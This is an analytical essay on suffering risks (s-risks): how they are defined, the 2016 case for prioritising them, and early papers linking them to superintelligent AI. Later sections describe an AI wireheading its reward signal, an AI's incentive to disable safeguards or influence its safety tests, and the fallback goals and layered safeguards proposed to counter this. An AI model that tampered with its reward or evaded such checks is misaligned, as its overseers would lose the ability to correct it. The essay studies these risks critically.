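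A further reply in the thread explains that calling the future an s-risk blurs the difference between fixing a problem within it and preventing it altogether. If a problem makes a small part of a utopia suffer, almost everyone would welcome a solution, but very few would welcome one that prevented the whole utopia. The example's wording may have contributed to this confusion. In the commenter's quotation, the s-risk is an event "leading to a future containing" both happy and unhappy beings, which makes the entire future sound like the problem. On the current page, the event only adds unhappy beings to a future that "already contains" the happy ones. Somebody seems to have rewritten the sentence to remove that impression, and the quotation shows that the example is older than the 2019 edit.

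Gloor, whom the Effective Altruism Foundation post credits with having "helped coin and establish the term s-risks", gave two reasons for the new definition in a 2022 comment under MichaelA's post. First, he and his former colleagues had received a lot of feedback that the old definition was off-putting, because calling the utopia with headaches an s-risk could suggest that somebody ought to prevent that utopia, which they never intended. Second, if the term covered things that even strongly suffering-focused people would not prioritize, readers might conclude that s-risks in general were unimportant. He thought s-risks under the new definition were unlikely to be a "rounding error" for most people who care about the long-term future, although they could still turn out to be negligible in practice if very bad futures were improbable enough or nobody could find a promising way to prevent them.

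Under the new definition, the headaches no longer count as an s-risk if much worse futures are at all likely. But the 10^25 unhappy beings might not count either. Suppose there is a one per cent chance of a future with 10^33 people in agony. That alone adds 10^31 to the expected number of sufferers, and 10^25 is only a millionth of that, which is hardly "significant". The Center on Long-Term Risk page still presents the old example as an s-risk just below the new definition, although it fit the 2016 definition well and is at best a doubtful fit for the new one.

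A commenter on the fund's thread raised a different problem. Suppose a catastrophe that would cause a tremendous amount of suffering is 99.9999999% certain to happen. Our expectation of future suffering already includes nearly all of it, so if the catastrophe happens, the total rises above what we expected by only one billionth of the catastrophe's size. If "significant" means well above the expected level of suffering, an almost certain catastrophe is not an s-risk, which is plainly wrong.

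The commenter also suggested fixing the definition by comparing the world where the event happens with the world where it doesn't. The difference is the full size of the catastrophe, however likely it was, so the catastrophe counts. I think the institute must have meant this, because "bring about" naturally implies a comparison with what would happen otherwise, but the published wording should have made that explicit.

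The fix leaves a second oddity. Say one event would cause 1 unit of suffering and is 90% likely, while an unrelated event would cause 1,000 units but has a one-in-a-million probability. Expected suffering is then about 0.9 units, and the smaller event is clearly significant. If we then learn that the larger event has a 50% chance of happening, expected suffering rises to about 501 units. The smaller event now accounts for only 0.2% of the total, so it may stop being an s-risk even though only our estimate of the other event has changed. The commenter expected some people to find this unintuitive. It is tolerable in a term for setting priorities, since priorities depend on what other risks there are, but it makes it difficult to say whether any particular scenario is an s-risk.

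### How reference entries classify s-risks now

Some reference pages still use the old definition. The *S-risk* topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes a risk "involving the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale". The LessWrong entry keeps the comparison with all suffering on Earth so far.

Both sites put s-risks under existential risk. LessWrong's editors argue for this from Bostrom's definition. The EA Forum page only lists "Existential risk" as the parent topic, perhaps just to help readers find related posts, so I wouldn't treat it as a considered judgment that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks.

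The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* also requires the suffering to be astronomical in scale. The center, which hosts Baumann's FAQ, is the other effective altruist organization devoted mainly to s-risks. *Facing Up to the Worst* gives an inescapable global dictatorship as one way an s-risk could come about, but notes that a dystopia qualifies only if its suffering is astronomical, for instance because it spreads to other planets. A dictatorship that ruled the Earth forever but never spread beyond it could therefore be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense without being an s-risk.

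## Why did the 2016 essay call suffering risks a neglected priority?

Althaus and Gloor thought that the future would contain more suffering than most people in their movement assumed, that avoiding the worst futures might be easier than reaching the best ones, and that almost nobody was trying to avoid the worst ones. They still accept that the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is greater than one and "plausibly quite a bit larger than that". This quotation and those below come from the edited version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk page.

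The 2016 essay argued that people with suffering-focused values should address s-risks before extinction risks. For everyone else, it called reducing s-risks "a plausible priority from the perspective of many value systems". The first argument rests largely on how people weigh suffering against happiness, while the second depends more on how much an extra researcher or donor could achieve.

### Buying lottery tickets

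Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Preventing a deadly pandemic makes it more likely that there will be a future, but doesn't determine which one. A tiny portion of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards. Other good tickets contain vast happiness and some serious suffering, somewhat like Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story that owes its happiness to the misery of one child. The bad tickets contain suffering on an unprecedented scale.

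Reducing extinction risk is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that person's normative exchange rate between the two.

Suppose the future will contain, on average, 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. At an exchange rate of 10, the unit of suffering cancels 10 units of happiness, which leaves 90, so the future is worth having. At an exchange rate of 1,000, it cancels 1,000 units, which leaves −900. Two people with these exchange rates could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether to make it more likely.

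Althaus later expressed the condition as a product of two ratios, both of suffering to happiness. The normative ratio is the exchange rate, 10 or 1,000 in the example. The expected ratio is 1 to 100, or 0.01, with suffering now the numerator. Multiplying them gives 0.1 for the first person and 10 for the second. The expected happiness outweighs the suffering only if the product is below 1. This is equivalent to the earlier condition because, if H is expected happiness, S expected suffering and N the exchange rate, H is greater than N × S exactly when N × (S/H) is less than 1.

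In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with Tobias Baumann, one participant thought that most disagreement about s-risks came from moral views. Baumann replied that both moral and factual disagreements played a significant role, and used Althaus's two ratios to distinguish them.

"Expected ratio" is a slightly risky phrase because the calculation requires average happiness divided by average suffering, which can differ a lot from the average of the ratios. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 95 of them there is one unit of happiness and two of suffering, and in the other five there are 1,000 units of happiness and one of suffering. Average happiness is about 51 and average suffering about 1.95, so the correct ratio is about 26 to 1. Averaging the ratios instead gives about 50 to 1. Someone with an exchange rate of 40 who used the wrong figure would buy tickets that have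 negative expected value by their own standards.

The same example shows how the authors can be fairly optimistic about expected happiness and still worried. They say in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios. In the example, 95 of 100 tickets contain more suffering than happiness, though the ratio of happiness to suffering across the whole lottery is 26 to 1. The participant in the question-and-answer session agreed that a small chance of a vast payoff dominates the expected value on many moral views, but thought the typical future would be much better than the present.

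The condition determines whether extinction-risk work is good, but not whether it is the best thing to do. Suppose again that the future is the 100-to-1 one, and that humanity will probably survive anyway. For someone with an exchange rate of 10, that future is worth 90, so lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.9, while preventing one per cent of the expected suffering is worth only 0.1. At an exchange rate of 50, both are worth 0.5, even though extinction-risk work is still clearly good. People with moderate exchange rates therefore need to know how easy each kind of work is, which the essay discusses only near the end.

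### Objections to the exchange rate

Happiness has no unit of measurement, and Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that estimates such as 100 to 1 seem meaningless without a specified exchange rate between happiness and suffering. For their discussion, they treat extreme happiness as roughly as good as extreme suffering is bad.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson raised a similar problem in a reply to Carl Shulman, who had argued that hardware built to produce pleasure and hardware built to produce pain would yield equal amounts per joule. Knutsson (2017) compared this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which no one can answer without first defining a unit of each.

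Part of this problem disappears if a person uses the same units throughout. Halving the unit of happiness doubles the expected ratio from 100 to 200, but it also doubles an exchange rate of 10 to 20, so the verdict stays the same. Two people who compare ratios without agreeing on units may still misunderstand each other. Consistent units also don't resolve Knutsson's deeper doubt about whether pleasure and pain can be added and subtracted at all. If they can't, the lottery has no sum.

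Some people may have no finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Mogensen (2023), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument from plausible principles that no amount of happiness can compensate for some depth of suffering. Southan explains in *Summary* that this would be only a partial answer to how we should weigh suffering against happiness. But it would mean that if a future in the lottery might contain suffering that deep, no expected ratio of happiness to suffering would be high enough to make up for it.

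Althaus and Gloor don't argue for a high exchange rate in this essay, but refer readers to Gloor's companion piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*. One intuition in that piece is that ethics is about making people happy, "rather than making happy people". On this view, ethics should solve problems, and a person who never exists has no problem to solve. The happiness of future people then does little to justify bringing them into existence, while their suffering still counts against it. Someone who thinks that a billion wonderful new lives are a great good will reject this premise, and with it the strongest version of the essay's conclusion.

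In the lottery, extinction is worth zero, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe might not stay empty after humans die out. Extraterrestrials, a civilization descended from other animals, or an uncontrolled AI that humans had built might colonize space instead, possibly with worse results. Suppose the replacement would be worth −200 to someone with an exchange rate of 250. Human survival in the 100-to-1 future is worth −150 to that person, which is terrible but better than the replacement.

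Real projects to prevent extinction also affect how good or bad the future is likely to be if humanity survives. Althaus and Gloor note that greater global stability plausibly makes both survival and a good future more likely. Shelters might help humanity survive a disaster but lead to a worse future if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and more dangerous arms races. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more emphasis on the favourable cases, arguing that efforts against extinction often promote peace and coordination. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also considers the risks together, partly because reducing one may increase another. The lottery analogy therefore suits pure survival work, such as shelters, much better than it suits, say, diplomacy.

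### Why people might underestimate future suffering

Althaus and Gloor grant that happiness probably outweighs suffering, but they argue that the margin is smaller than people think. Some of their reasons are psychological. People avoid thinking about horrors. They also have an optimism bias, a tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance and severity of bad ones, and they are prone to wishful thinking, judging an outcome more probable because they want it.

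S-risks may also be neglected because they are less motivating to work on. Working towards a utopia is inspiring, whereas thinking about vast suffering every day is often demotivating and may lead to depression. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. The victims of an s-risk would live in the distant future, and many might have small or strange minds that evoke little empathy.

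These are decent reasons to double-check an optimistic forecast, but not to change it by any particular amount. If the true ratio is 10,000 to 1 and bias has inflated it to a million to 1, people with an exchange rate of 10 still have no reason to reconsider. Optimism bias has mainly been found in what people expect for their own lives, and someone can be confident about their marriage but gloomy about civilization. Bias can also make people too pessimistic. Those who have made a career of preventing suffering may find it easier than others to imagine dystopias, and may have more reason to want their field to be important.

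Another reason is unfamiliarity. The essay says that people who discussed smarter-than-human AI usually assumed it would lead to either utopia or extinction, and rarely mentioned that an indifferent AI might create suffering as a by-product. People who leave out a whole class of outcomes like this will underestimate future suffering, whatever their temperament. Tomasik, whose own essay is cited for examples, extends the point to "black swans", possibilities that nobody has thought of or perhaps could even comprehend. But people haven't thought of every source of happiness either, so unknown possibilities don't automatically make the future look worse.

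Althaus and Gloor report that unnamed "notable effective altruists" had privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They considered this far too high, because anyone who accepts that their whole picture of the future might be mistaken should arrive at a less lopsided ratio.

Suppose, for example, that someone is 99% sure the future will contain a million units of happiness and one of suffering, and gives a 1% chance to a future with a million units of each. Expected happiness is still a million, but expected suffering rises from 1 to about 10,000, so the ratio falls to about 100 to 1. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the second future would halve the original ratio. To keep an estimate of 1,000,000 to 1, a person has to be almost certain that suffering on that scale won't occur.

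The result depends heavily on how much happiness and suffering the bad futures contain. If people who deliberately pursue happiness produce a thousand times more of it than a careless civilization produces of either happiness or suffering, the second picture contains only 1,000 units of each. The same 1% doubt then lowers the ratio to about 90,000 to 1, which is still high enough for anyone without a very strong focus on suffering. Uncertainty is a good argument against a ratio of a million to 1, but it doesn't show that the ratio is close to 1 to 1.

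Althaus and Gloor say history makes an extreme ratio look even less credible, although it doesn't settle the matter either. They concede that technology has improved human welfare in many ways but note that its record for animals is negative because of factory farming. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, largely agrees. In *Better Futures* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse write that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

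Brauner and Grosse-Holz used a simple mathematical model to try to extrapolate from today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals to a future in space. The future came out positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, so the square root gives the huge number of small wild animals much more influence. The choice of weights can therefore reverse the answer, and nobody knows how to make that choice.

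### Many ways for things to go wrong

Althaus and Gloor argue that their prediction doesn't depend on any particular story about astronomical suffering, though each one sounds far-fetched. The prediction is a disjunction, meaning that it is correct if at least one of several possibilities happens. They cite 1993 research by Bar-Hillel and Neter on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge a disjunction to be less likely than one of the possibilities it includes. A disjunction can't be less likely than any of its possibilities, but people easily make this mistake when each possibility seems improbable by itself.

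If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of 1%, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, and the chance that at least one happens is about 9.6%. The essay does not include these figures, but they show how a list of remote possibilities can add up to a serious one.

The scenarios probably aren't independent. Many of them require a civilization to spread through space, and many require that computer programs can suffer. Suppose all ten depend on the same precondition, which has a 2% chance of being true, and that each has a 50% chance if it is. Each scenario still has an overall probability of 1%, but the chance of at least one is now only about 2%, because none can happen if the precondition is false. The chance would be 1% if the scenarios always occurred together and 10% if no two could occur together.

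Whether the scenarios are independent matters less than it may seem, because the lottery depends on expected suffering, and expected amounts add up either way. If each scenario would cause one unit of suffering, ten scenarios at 1% each contribute 0.1 units in total. Dependence only changes how the suffering is distributed, with a smaller chance of a correspondingly worse disaster. The exception is when scenarios compete for the same resources, since two scenarios can't each take up a whole galaxy.

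A more serious problem is that the probability of a scenario may be far below 1% if it requires space colonization, artificial sentience, a powerful agent without compassion and a reason for that agent to create suffering. Ten scenarios with a chance of one in a million each give a total of about one in 100,000. Listing more scenarios strengthens the argument only if their individual probabilities aren't negligible. The essay's only evidence that they aren't is that evolution, also an indifferent process, filled the world with suffering wild animals. It describes this precedent as weak support.

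### Accidental happiness

One could write the same kind of list for happiness. An indifferent AI that runs vast numbers of programs might create happy ones by accident, just as evolution produced pleasure as well as pain. If the two lists are equally long and probable, the disjunction argument is as much a reason for hope as for worry.

Althaus and Gloor concede this in their tenth footnote, where they write that many of the sources of suffering they mention "could symmetrically also lead to the instantiation of unintended pleasure". A reader quoted part of this footnote, citing its number, in a 2017 online discussion, so at least some of it is older than the essay's 2019 edit.

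The essay gives two answers. The first is that accidental suffering matters more than accidental happiness to anyone who puts even slightly more weight on suffering. This is correct, but it is a moral answer to a factual objection. Suppose a future contains 10 units each of accidental happiness and accidental suffering, plus 90 units of happiness that people created on purpose. If one unit of suffering counts as much as three units of happiness, the accidental part is worth −20, so it would be good to prevent it, but the whole future is still worth 70. For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, the accidental part is worth zero.

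The essay's other reason is that good things are harder to make by accident. Because human values are complex, the essay argues, fewer arrangements of matter would count as something we value highly than as strong suffering. Its example is a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical brain that forms by chance from the random motion of particles. Many people wouldn't care much if such a brain felt a few seconds of intense happiness, because the experience would have no connection to a life or to anything the brain had wanted. Many would still be concerned about a few seconds of agony.

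The example captures a common intuition, but it shows only that people set a higher standard for what is good than for what is bad, not that accidental agony is more likely than accidental bliss. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, would value the happy brain as highly as any other being with the same few seconds of bliss, so would see no asymmetry. The number of possible arrangements of matter is also a poor guide to probability, since an AI doesn't choose among them at random.

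Knutsson suggests a better reason to doubt the symmetry. Pain machines might be easier or cheaper to design than pleasure machines, even if the finished machines produced equal amounts of pain and pleasure per joule. He offers this only as a possibility, and the reverse is also possible.

The strongest reply to the essay concerns outcomes that agents intend. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents will probably value either what we value or things we are neutral about, and are very unlikely to value what we disvalue. Many people want to create happiness for its own sake, but hardly anyone wants to create suffering for its own sake. If powerful agents shape the future according to their preferences, this asymmetry favours happiness, even if accidental outcomes are evenly balanced between the two.

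On most moral views, that is a good argument for the claim in their title, but it is compatible with much of the essay. Althaus and Gloor had already accepted that expected happiness is greater than expected suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, and that strongly disvalue-focused people may not want humanity to colonize space even if the ratio becomes much better than it is today.

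### Is avoiding the worst easier?

Althaus and Gloor also raise an objection from people who put only a little extra weight on suffering. If agents who care about both happiness and suffering control the future, there will be far more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. Althaus and Gloor call this "a valid concern", but reply that it leaves out how much difference people can make.

The 2016 essay argues that creating vast happiness without also causing vast suffering requires "hitting a bulls-eye in the space of all possible outcomes", and that steering away from broad classes of terrible outcomes "could arguably be easier". For AI, it recommends worst-case safety work, which tries to make the worst failures less likely and doesn't depend on getting everything right.

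MacAskill and Moorhouse later argued in detail that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, which they define as at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. On views where value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On some other views, which limit how much value there can be and score good and bad things separately, a future can fall short of mostly great if one resource in 10^22 goes towards something bad. Such a view gives even people who aim for utopia a reason to prevent small amounts of suffering.

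But the difficulty of achieving the best outcomes doesn't make the worst ones easy to prevent. Most futures that fall short of the best are not among the worst. If terrible futures are unlikely anyway, avoiding them is easy only because it will probably happen without help, which leaves little for extra effort to improve. If they are likely, strong forces such as competition or indifference must be behind them, and those may be hard to resist. A donor needs to know how much a given effort would change the probability, and the essay contains no estimate of that.

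MacAskill is sceptical on this point. He estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things, which is on the low side for the essay's argument but well above equal weight. Even so, he suspects that working towards very good futures is generally a higher priority than working on s-risks, though he is "far from certain". He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the active creation of bad things. He also says that tractable ways to reduce s-risks are hard to find, and that this has led many people who focus on s-risks to conclude that they are "clueless", meaning roughly that they can't tell whether their actions will do more good than harm. The difficulty of finding good projects nine years after the essay predicted easy gains is significant evidence against its optimism, although it doesn't prove that there are none.

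### Almost nobody was working on it

The last step in the argument is that s-risks are neglected. Effective altruists often look for problems that few people work on, because the first researchers can do the easiest and most useful things. Althaus and Gloor expected "several low-hanging fruits" among ways to reduce s-risks. They said their institute was so far the only organization that focused mainly on s-risks.

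The 2016 essay adds in a footnote that other organizations, especially the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, had put significant effort into reducing s-risks and had helped identify them in valuable ways. Its claim is therefore that s-risks received a small share of the total effort to improve the long-term future, and it gives no figure for that share. The estimate depends on which work counts as reducing s-risks. Much AI safety research already did so if making AI follow human values also prevents most of the suffering it might cause. But if the worst failures need special precautions, very few people were working on them.

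The essay attributes the neglect of s-risks mainly to the biases and gaps in awareness described above, and if that is right, there may well be easy work left to do. But people may also neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to try. The lack of attention to s-risks in 2016 was fairly good evidence that few people had looked, since the subject had only just been named, but much weaker evidence that those who did look would find something useful to try.

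The field has since grown a little. The Center for Reducing Suffering now advises people who want to help others effectively to consider making s-risks a top priority, especially if they think s-risks are morally important or neglected in practice. The institute's later introduction, Anthony DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses why reducing s-risks "could be a candidate for a top priority" among causes that aim to influence the long-term future. DiGiovanni's wording is close to Althaus and Gloor's advice to readers in general, but much more cautious than their advice to those with suffering-focused values.

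## How did the institute's first papers connect suffering risks to AI?

FRI's researchers thought that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might one day control most of what happens, including how much suffering there is. Gloor's June 2016 report described how such an AI could create vast suffering without anyone wanting it, and proposed ways to limit the harm if people lost control of it. In December 2017, Sotala and Gloor argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that a superintelligence could prevent them as well as cause them. The 2017 paper cites research on people and animals, but neither paper includes an experiment or estimates how probable an s-risk is.

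### Three kinds of failure

According to Gloor, an AI can reliably bring about a utopia only if several things go right at once. The right people have to build the first superintelligence. They have to work out which values it should have, find a way to give it those values, and protect it against many other mistakes, such as a faulty theory of how to make decisions. If these were four independent steps with a 50% chance each, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time. Others in AI safety were already aiming for that best case. Gloor's report is about the other 94%, where the amount of suffering could vary enormously. He divided the bad outcomes into three types:

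- In "controlled AI gone bad", the builders give the AI exactly the goals they intended, but the goals are bad. They might tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of the rulers might enjoy hurting others.
- In a near miss, the builders try to give the AI good values and almost succeed. It might want to fill the universe with humanlike beings in conditions that the programmers meant to be pleasant, but a programming mistake makes those conditions miserable.
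- Uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended it to act on at such a scale. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It has no interest in suffering, but it might build workers that suffer.

Getting an AI's goals almost right can be worse than getting them completely wrong. An AI designed to make paperclips has no reason to fill the universe with people, while one designed to create people, but with an incorrect model of what is good for them, will make as many as it can. Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of values that could mislead an AI learning from humans. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, and they thought preventing these mattered more than preventing the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values might sacrifice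 a great deal of wellbeing for them.

Partial progress in AI safety could therefore increase suffering. Suppose there is a 10% chance of utopia, a 5% chance of a near miss with 100 units of suffering, and an 85% chance of an uncontrolled AI that causes 10 units. Expected suffering is 13.5 units. If safety research raises the chance of utopia to 20% and of a near miss to 15%, leaving 65% for uncontrolled AI, expected suffering rises to 21.5 units even though utopia is twice as likely. The papers don't contain figures like these, and expected suffering would fall if near misses were less likely or milder.

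Even a controlled AI with benevolent goals might cause a lot of suffering. Classical utilitarianism aims for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives, so taking a day to design colonization robots that couldn't suffer would lose about 9 × 10^18. A utilitarian AI that took the estimate literally might send robots that suffer rather than wait. Gloor thought an AI that also cooperated with people focused on suffering might avoid most of this suffering, perhaps while giving up no more than 15% of the happiness it could otherwise create, but he doesn't say how he arrived at 15%.

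### Suffering as a by-product

Gloor was most worried about an AI that is indifferent to suffering. Such an AI would probably try to colonize space, because more resources help with almost any goal. It would then need workers, factories and computers. If some of these could suffer, and building them that way was even slightly useful, the AI would have no reason to avoid it. With the resources of whole galaxies, the total suffering would be astronomical even if only a small share of the minds it built suffered.

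The first source of such suffering is the suffering subroutine. An AI might design new technology and run its colonies using huge numbers of "robot workers" and "robot scientists", which could be programs very unlike human workers. Pain guides the behaviour of many animals, so Sotala and Gloor suggest it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. The 2016 report, however, says it is unclear whether the workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered.

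It is also unclear which programs could suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that present-day systems for automated news reporting and stock trading might be at least somewhat conscious. In *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik sees no sharp boundary between humans and simpler subroutines, since both take in information, process it and produce a response. Sotala and Gloor also mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's work on suffering, and note that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model. A future full of simple programs could therefore be a catastrophe on Tomasik's view but contain no suffering on a stricter one.

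The 2017 paper offers a new answer to the objection that an indifferent AI might create as much happiness as suffering by accident. It cites the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Fear makes an animal flee and disgust makes it avoid something, whereas joy encourages play, which gradually builds skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers might have a use for the quick, specific reactions but little use for workers who build up resources of their own. Its workers could then have negative emotions and almost no positive ones.

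This is a better reason to expect an imbalance than the 2016 essay's thought experiment about a randomly formed brain, because it concerns what an AI would find useful. But it applies a hypothesis about human emotions to machines that may not have emotions like ours. Even if the hypothesis holds for machines, an AI might want its robot scientists to be playful.

A second source is ancestor simulations. A superintelligence might simulate the evolution of life many times on planet-sized computers, to study psychology or to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain minds that feel, they would repeat the suffering of wild animals and humans. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Gloor says only that the simulations might be this detailed. An AI might learn the same things from cruder simulations,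 just as forecasters predict the weather without simulating every molecule of air.

The third source, warfare, is the least developed. AIs from different civilizations might meet in space and fight over resources, but the report doesn't explain who would suffer in such a war. The 2017 paper instead discusses extortion, in which an AI creates or threatens to create suffering minds because its opponent cares about them. This mechanism is clearer, but here the AI creates suffering deliberately to get its way, rather than as a by-product.

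### Paperclip protectors

Gloor argued that an AI with modest goals could cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser, an idea he credits to Shulman. His example is a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping a single paperclip safe.

Suppose each AI controls a billion stars, and the suffering occurs in the research, defence and planning that help it reach its goal, while paperclips feel nothing. The maximiser does this supporting work only while it yields more paperclips than making them directly would. Suppose this takes 1% of its stars, or ten million. The protector needs almost nothing for its one paperclip, so it can use nearly all its stars to guard against increasingly unlikely threats, for example by simulating every civilization that might come and take the paperclip. If it does, it causes about a hundred times as much suffering as the maximiser.

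Supporting work takes resources that the maximiser could turn into paperclips, whereas the protector has almost no other use for them. Even so, the protector might not do much of this work. After a few million simulations it may have learned everything relevant to its paperclip, and it would then stop if it put even a small value on saving energy. In a footnote, Gloor adds that protectors may be easier to compromise with. A maximiser could offer a protector some benefit in return for turning its spare stars into paperclips, which would remove most of the difference between them. The argument is ingenious, but it rests only on reasoning about imaginary agents.

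In 2016, after the AI company DeepMind's recent success, Gloor thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible. Such a system might "wirehead", meaning that it tampers with its own reward signal to keep it at the maximum. Its only remaining goal would then be to protect that signal, much like the paperclip protector. He concluded that safety work on reinforcement learning might be especially valuable for reducing suffering.

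### Making failure less terrible

Gloor used "fail-safe" for measures that reduce the suffering an AI causes if people fail to control it. In the original title of his report, he wrote that these "might be our top intervention". The Center on Long-Term Risk's current copy has the same argument but a milder title, "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". He explains that FRI had spent too much effort on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. That question seemed less important once he divided the field into parts, some of which were clearly worth supporting.

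Some of his fail-safe proposals concern which problems to solve first. Researchers could start with the mistakes that would cause the worst near misses, so that later progress is less likely to end in one. They could also focus on the approach to AI whose failure would be worst, as long as their work doesn't speed up its development.

The other proposals are about "graceful" failure. A backup goal would be a second, simpler and less ambitious goal that the AI would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety tests. Gloor thought it would be difficult to choose tests that people with different values could accept and to make sure the AI switched when it should.

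He also proposed that researchers run early experiments with a dummy goal that is easy to program, hard enough to be a useful measure of progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. This might appeal even to developers who think such a leap is very unlikely, since they have to test their systems with some goal anyway.

The report's argument, like the September essay's, depends on the worst outcomes being easier to avoid than the best ones are to reach. A developer who can't get an AI to understand human happiness might still be able to stop it from running simulations of people. But to give the AI a backup goal, someone has to find one that stays harmless when a superintelligence pursues it, define what counts as failure, and build a switch that the AI won't disable. Doing all of this would require solving a large part of the problem of controlling AI.

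A later post, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, takes up the third requirement. By default, an AI would have a reason to remove a safeguard that interferes with its goal, perhaps by rewriting its own code. Based on a paper by Gloor's colleague Caspar Oesterheld, the post suggests making both goals part of one instruction, roughly "pursue A if the tests are passed, and otherwise pursue B". Switching to B when the tests fail would then be part of what the AI is trying to do, so it may have no reason to resist the switch. It could still have a reason to influence the tests if it found one goal easier to achieve than the other.

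The post also recommends combining many unreliable safeguards. Five independent safeguards that each work half the time would all fail only about 3% of the time. The safeguards would probably not be independent against a superintelligence, because an AI clever enough to get around one might well get around the rest. The post concedes that many, and possibly all, of its ideas may be infeasible.

Sotala and Gloor repeated the proposal for backup goals almost word for word, calling them "fallback goals", and added a warning. The obvious fallback goal for people worried about s-risks would be to reduce suffering. But if there were several superintelligences, the others could control an AI with that goal by threatening to create large amounts of suffering, so the goal could give them a motive to create it.

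They also discuss a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, for keeping the design of a good AI far from that of a terrible one. If an AI contains a complete description of human values, a single misplaced minus sign could make it pursue the opposite of everything we value. An AI without the complete description couldn't make this mistake, because it wouldn't have the information to work out what we would find worse than death. This protects against near misses, but it rules out the most ambitious plans for a utopia designed by AI.

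### A third column on Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's 2002 grid has nothing more severe than "terminal". In 2013 he added the word "hellish" beyond it but did not give any examples. Sotala and Gloor supplied some:

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | A thinner ozone layer | Human extinction | A hell that includes everyone |
| **Personal** | A stolen car | Dying | Long torture that ends in death |

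They argue for the new column by starting at the bottom row and working up. Some people consider certain states worse than death, and in countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, some have chosen to die rather than go on living in them. By analogy, a civilization could suffer a fate worse than extinction. The analogy is reasonable if a terrible future for a civilization just means terrible lives for most of its members. But the euthanasia evidence is about illness, and people who choose to die have usually known a better life, unlike beings created only to suffer.

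The table also simplifies Bostrom's scheme. It puts only death and extinction under "terminal", but his original examples included permanent enslavement and a lifetime in prison. Some of what he called terminal might now belong in the hellish column, depending on how much the victims suffer.

Bostrom's argument against "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, has to change once extinction is no longer the worst case. He had rejected the rule because he took the worst case to be extinction whatever we do, which would leave us no reason to try to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following maximin means avoiding those instead. This helps only if some action can completely rule out the worst of them. If every available action leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome, maximin still gives no reason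 to prefer one action over another.

How severe an s-risk is compared with extinction depends on its type and on a person's values. Classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it were the only way to create even more happiness, but they would never accept a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all time. Prioritarians, who give more weight to helping the worst off, would object sooner. Rights-based theories would object if, for example, minds had no way to escape their suffering. The paper concludes that nearly all plausible value systems would want to avoid s-risks. This is easy to accept, but it is a weaker claim than saying s-risks are as bad as extinction, and according to a footnote, the paper did not survey intuitions on the other side.

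### Are s-risks as probable as extinction?

The abstract describes s-risks as being of "comparable severity and probability" to extinction risks. The paper argues only that several kinds of s-risk have a "reasonable probability", which is a weaker claim. It also doesn't estimate the probability of extinction, so it doesn't support the comparison with figures.

Sotala and Gloor begin with reasons for optimism. Bostrom had argued that a civilization able to colonize space could probably also make its members' lives worth living. Ben West, another effective altruist, had argued that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". In his view, people keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

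The reply is that people don't always use technology to improve lives. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which sent nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. In 2012 humans slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, many of them from factory farms. These examples show that technical progress can be accompanied by enormous suffering, but not how often it will be in the future.

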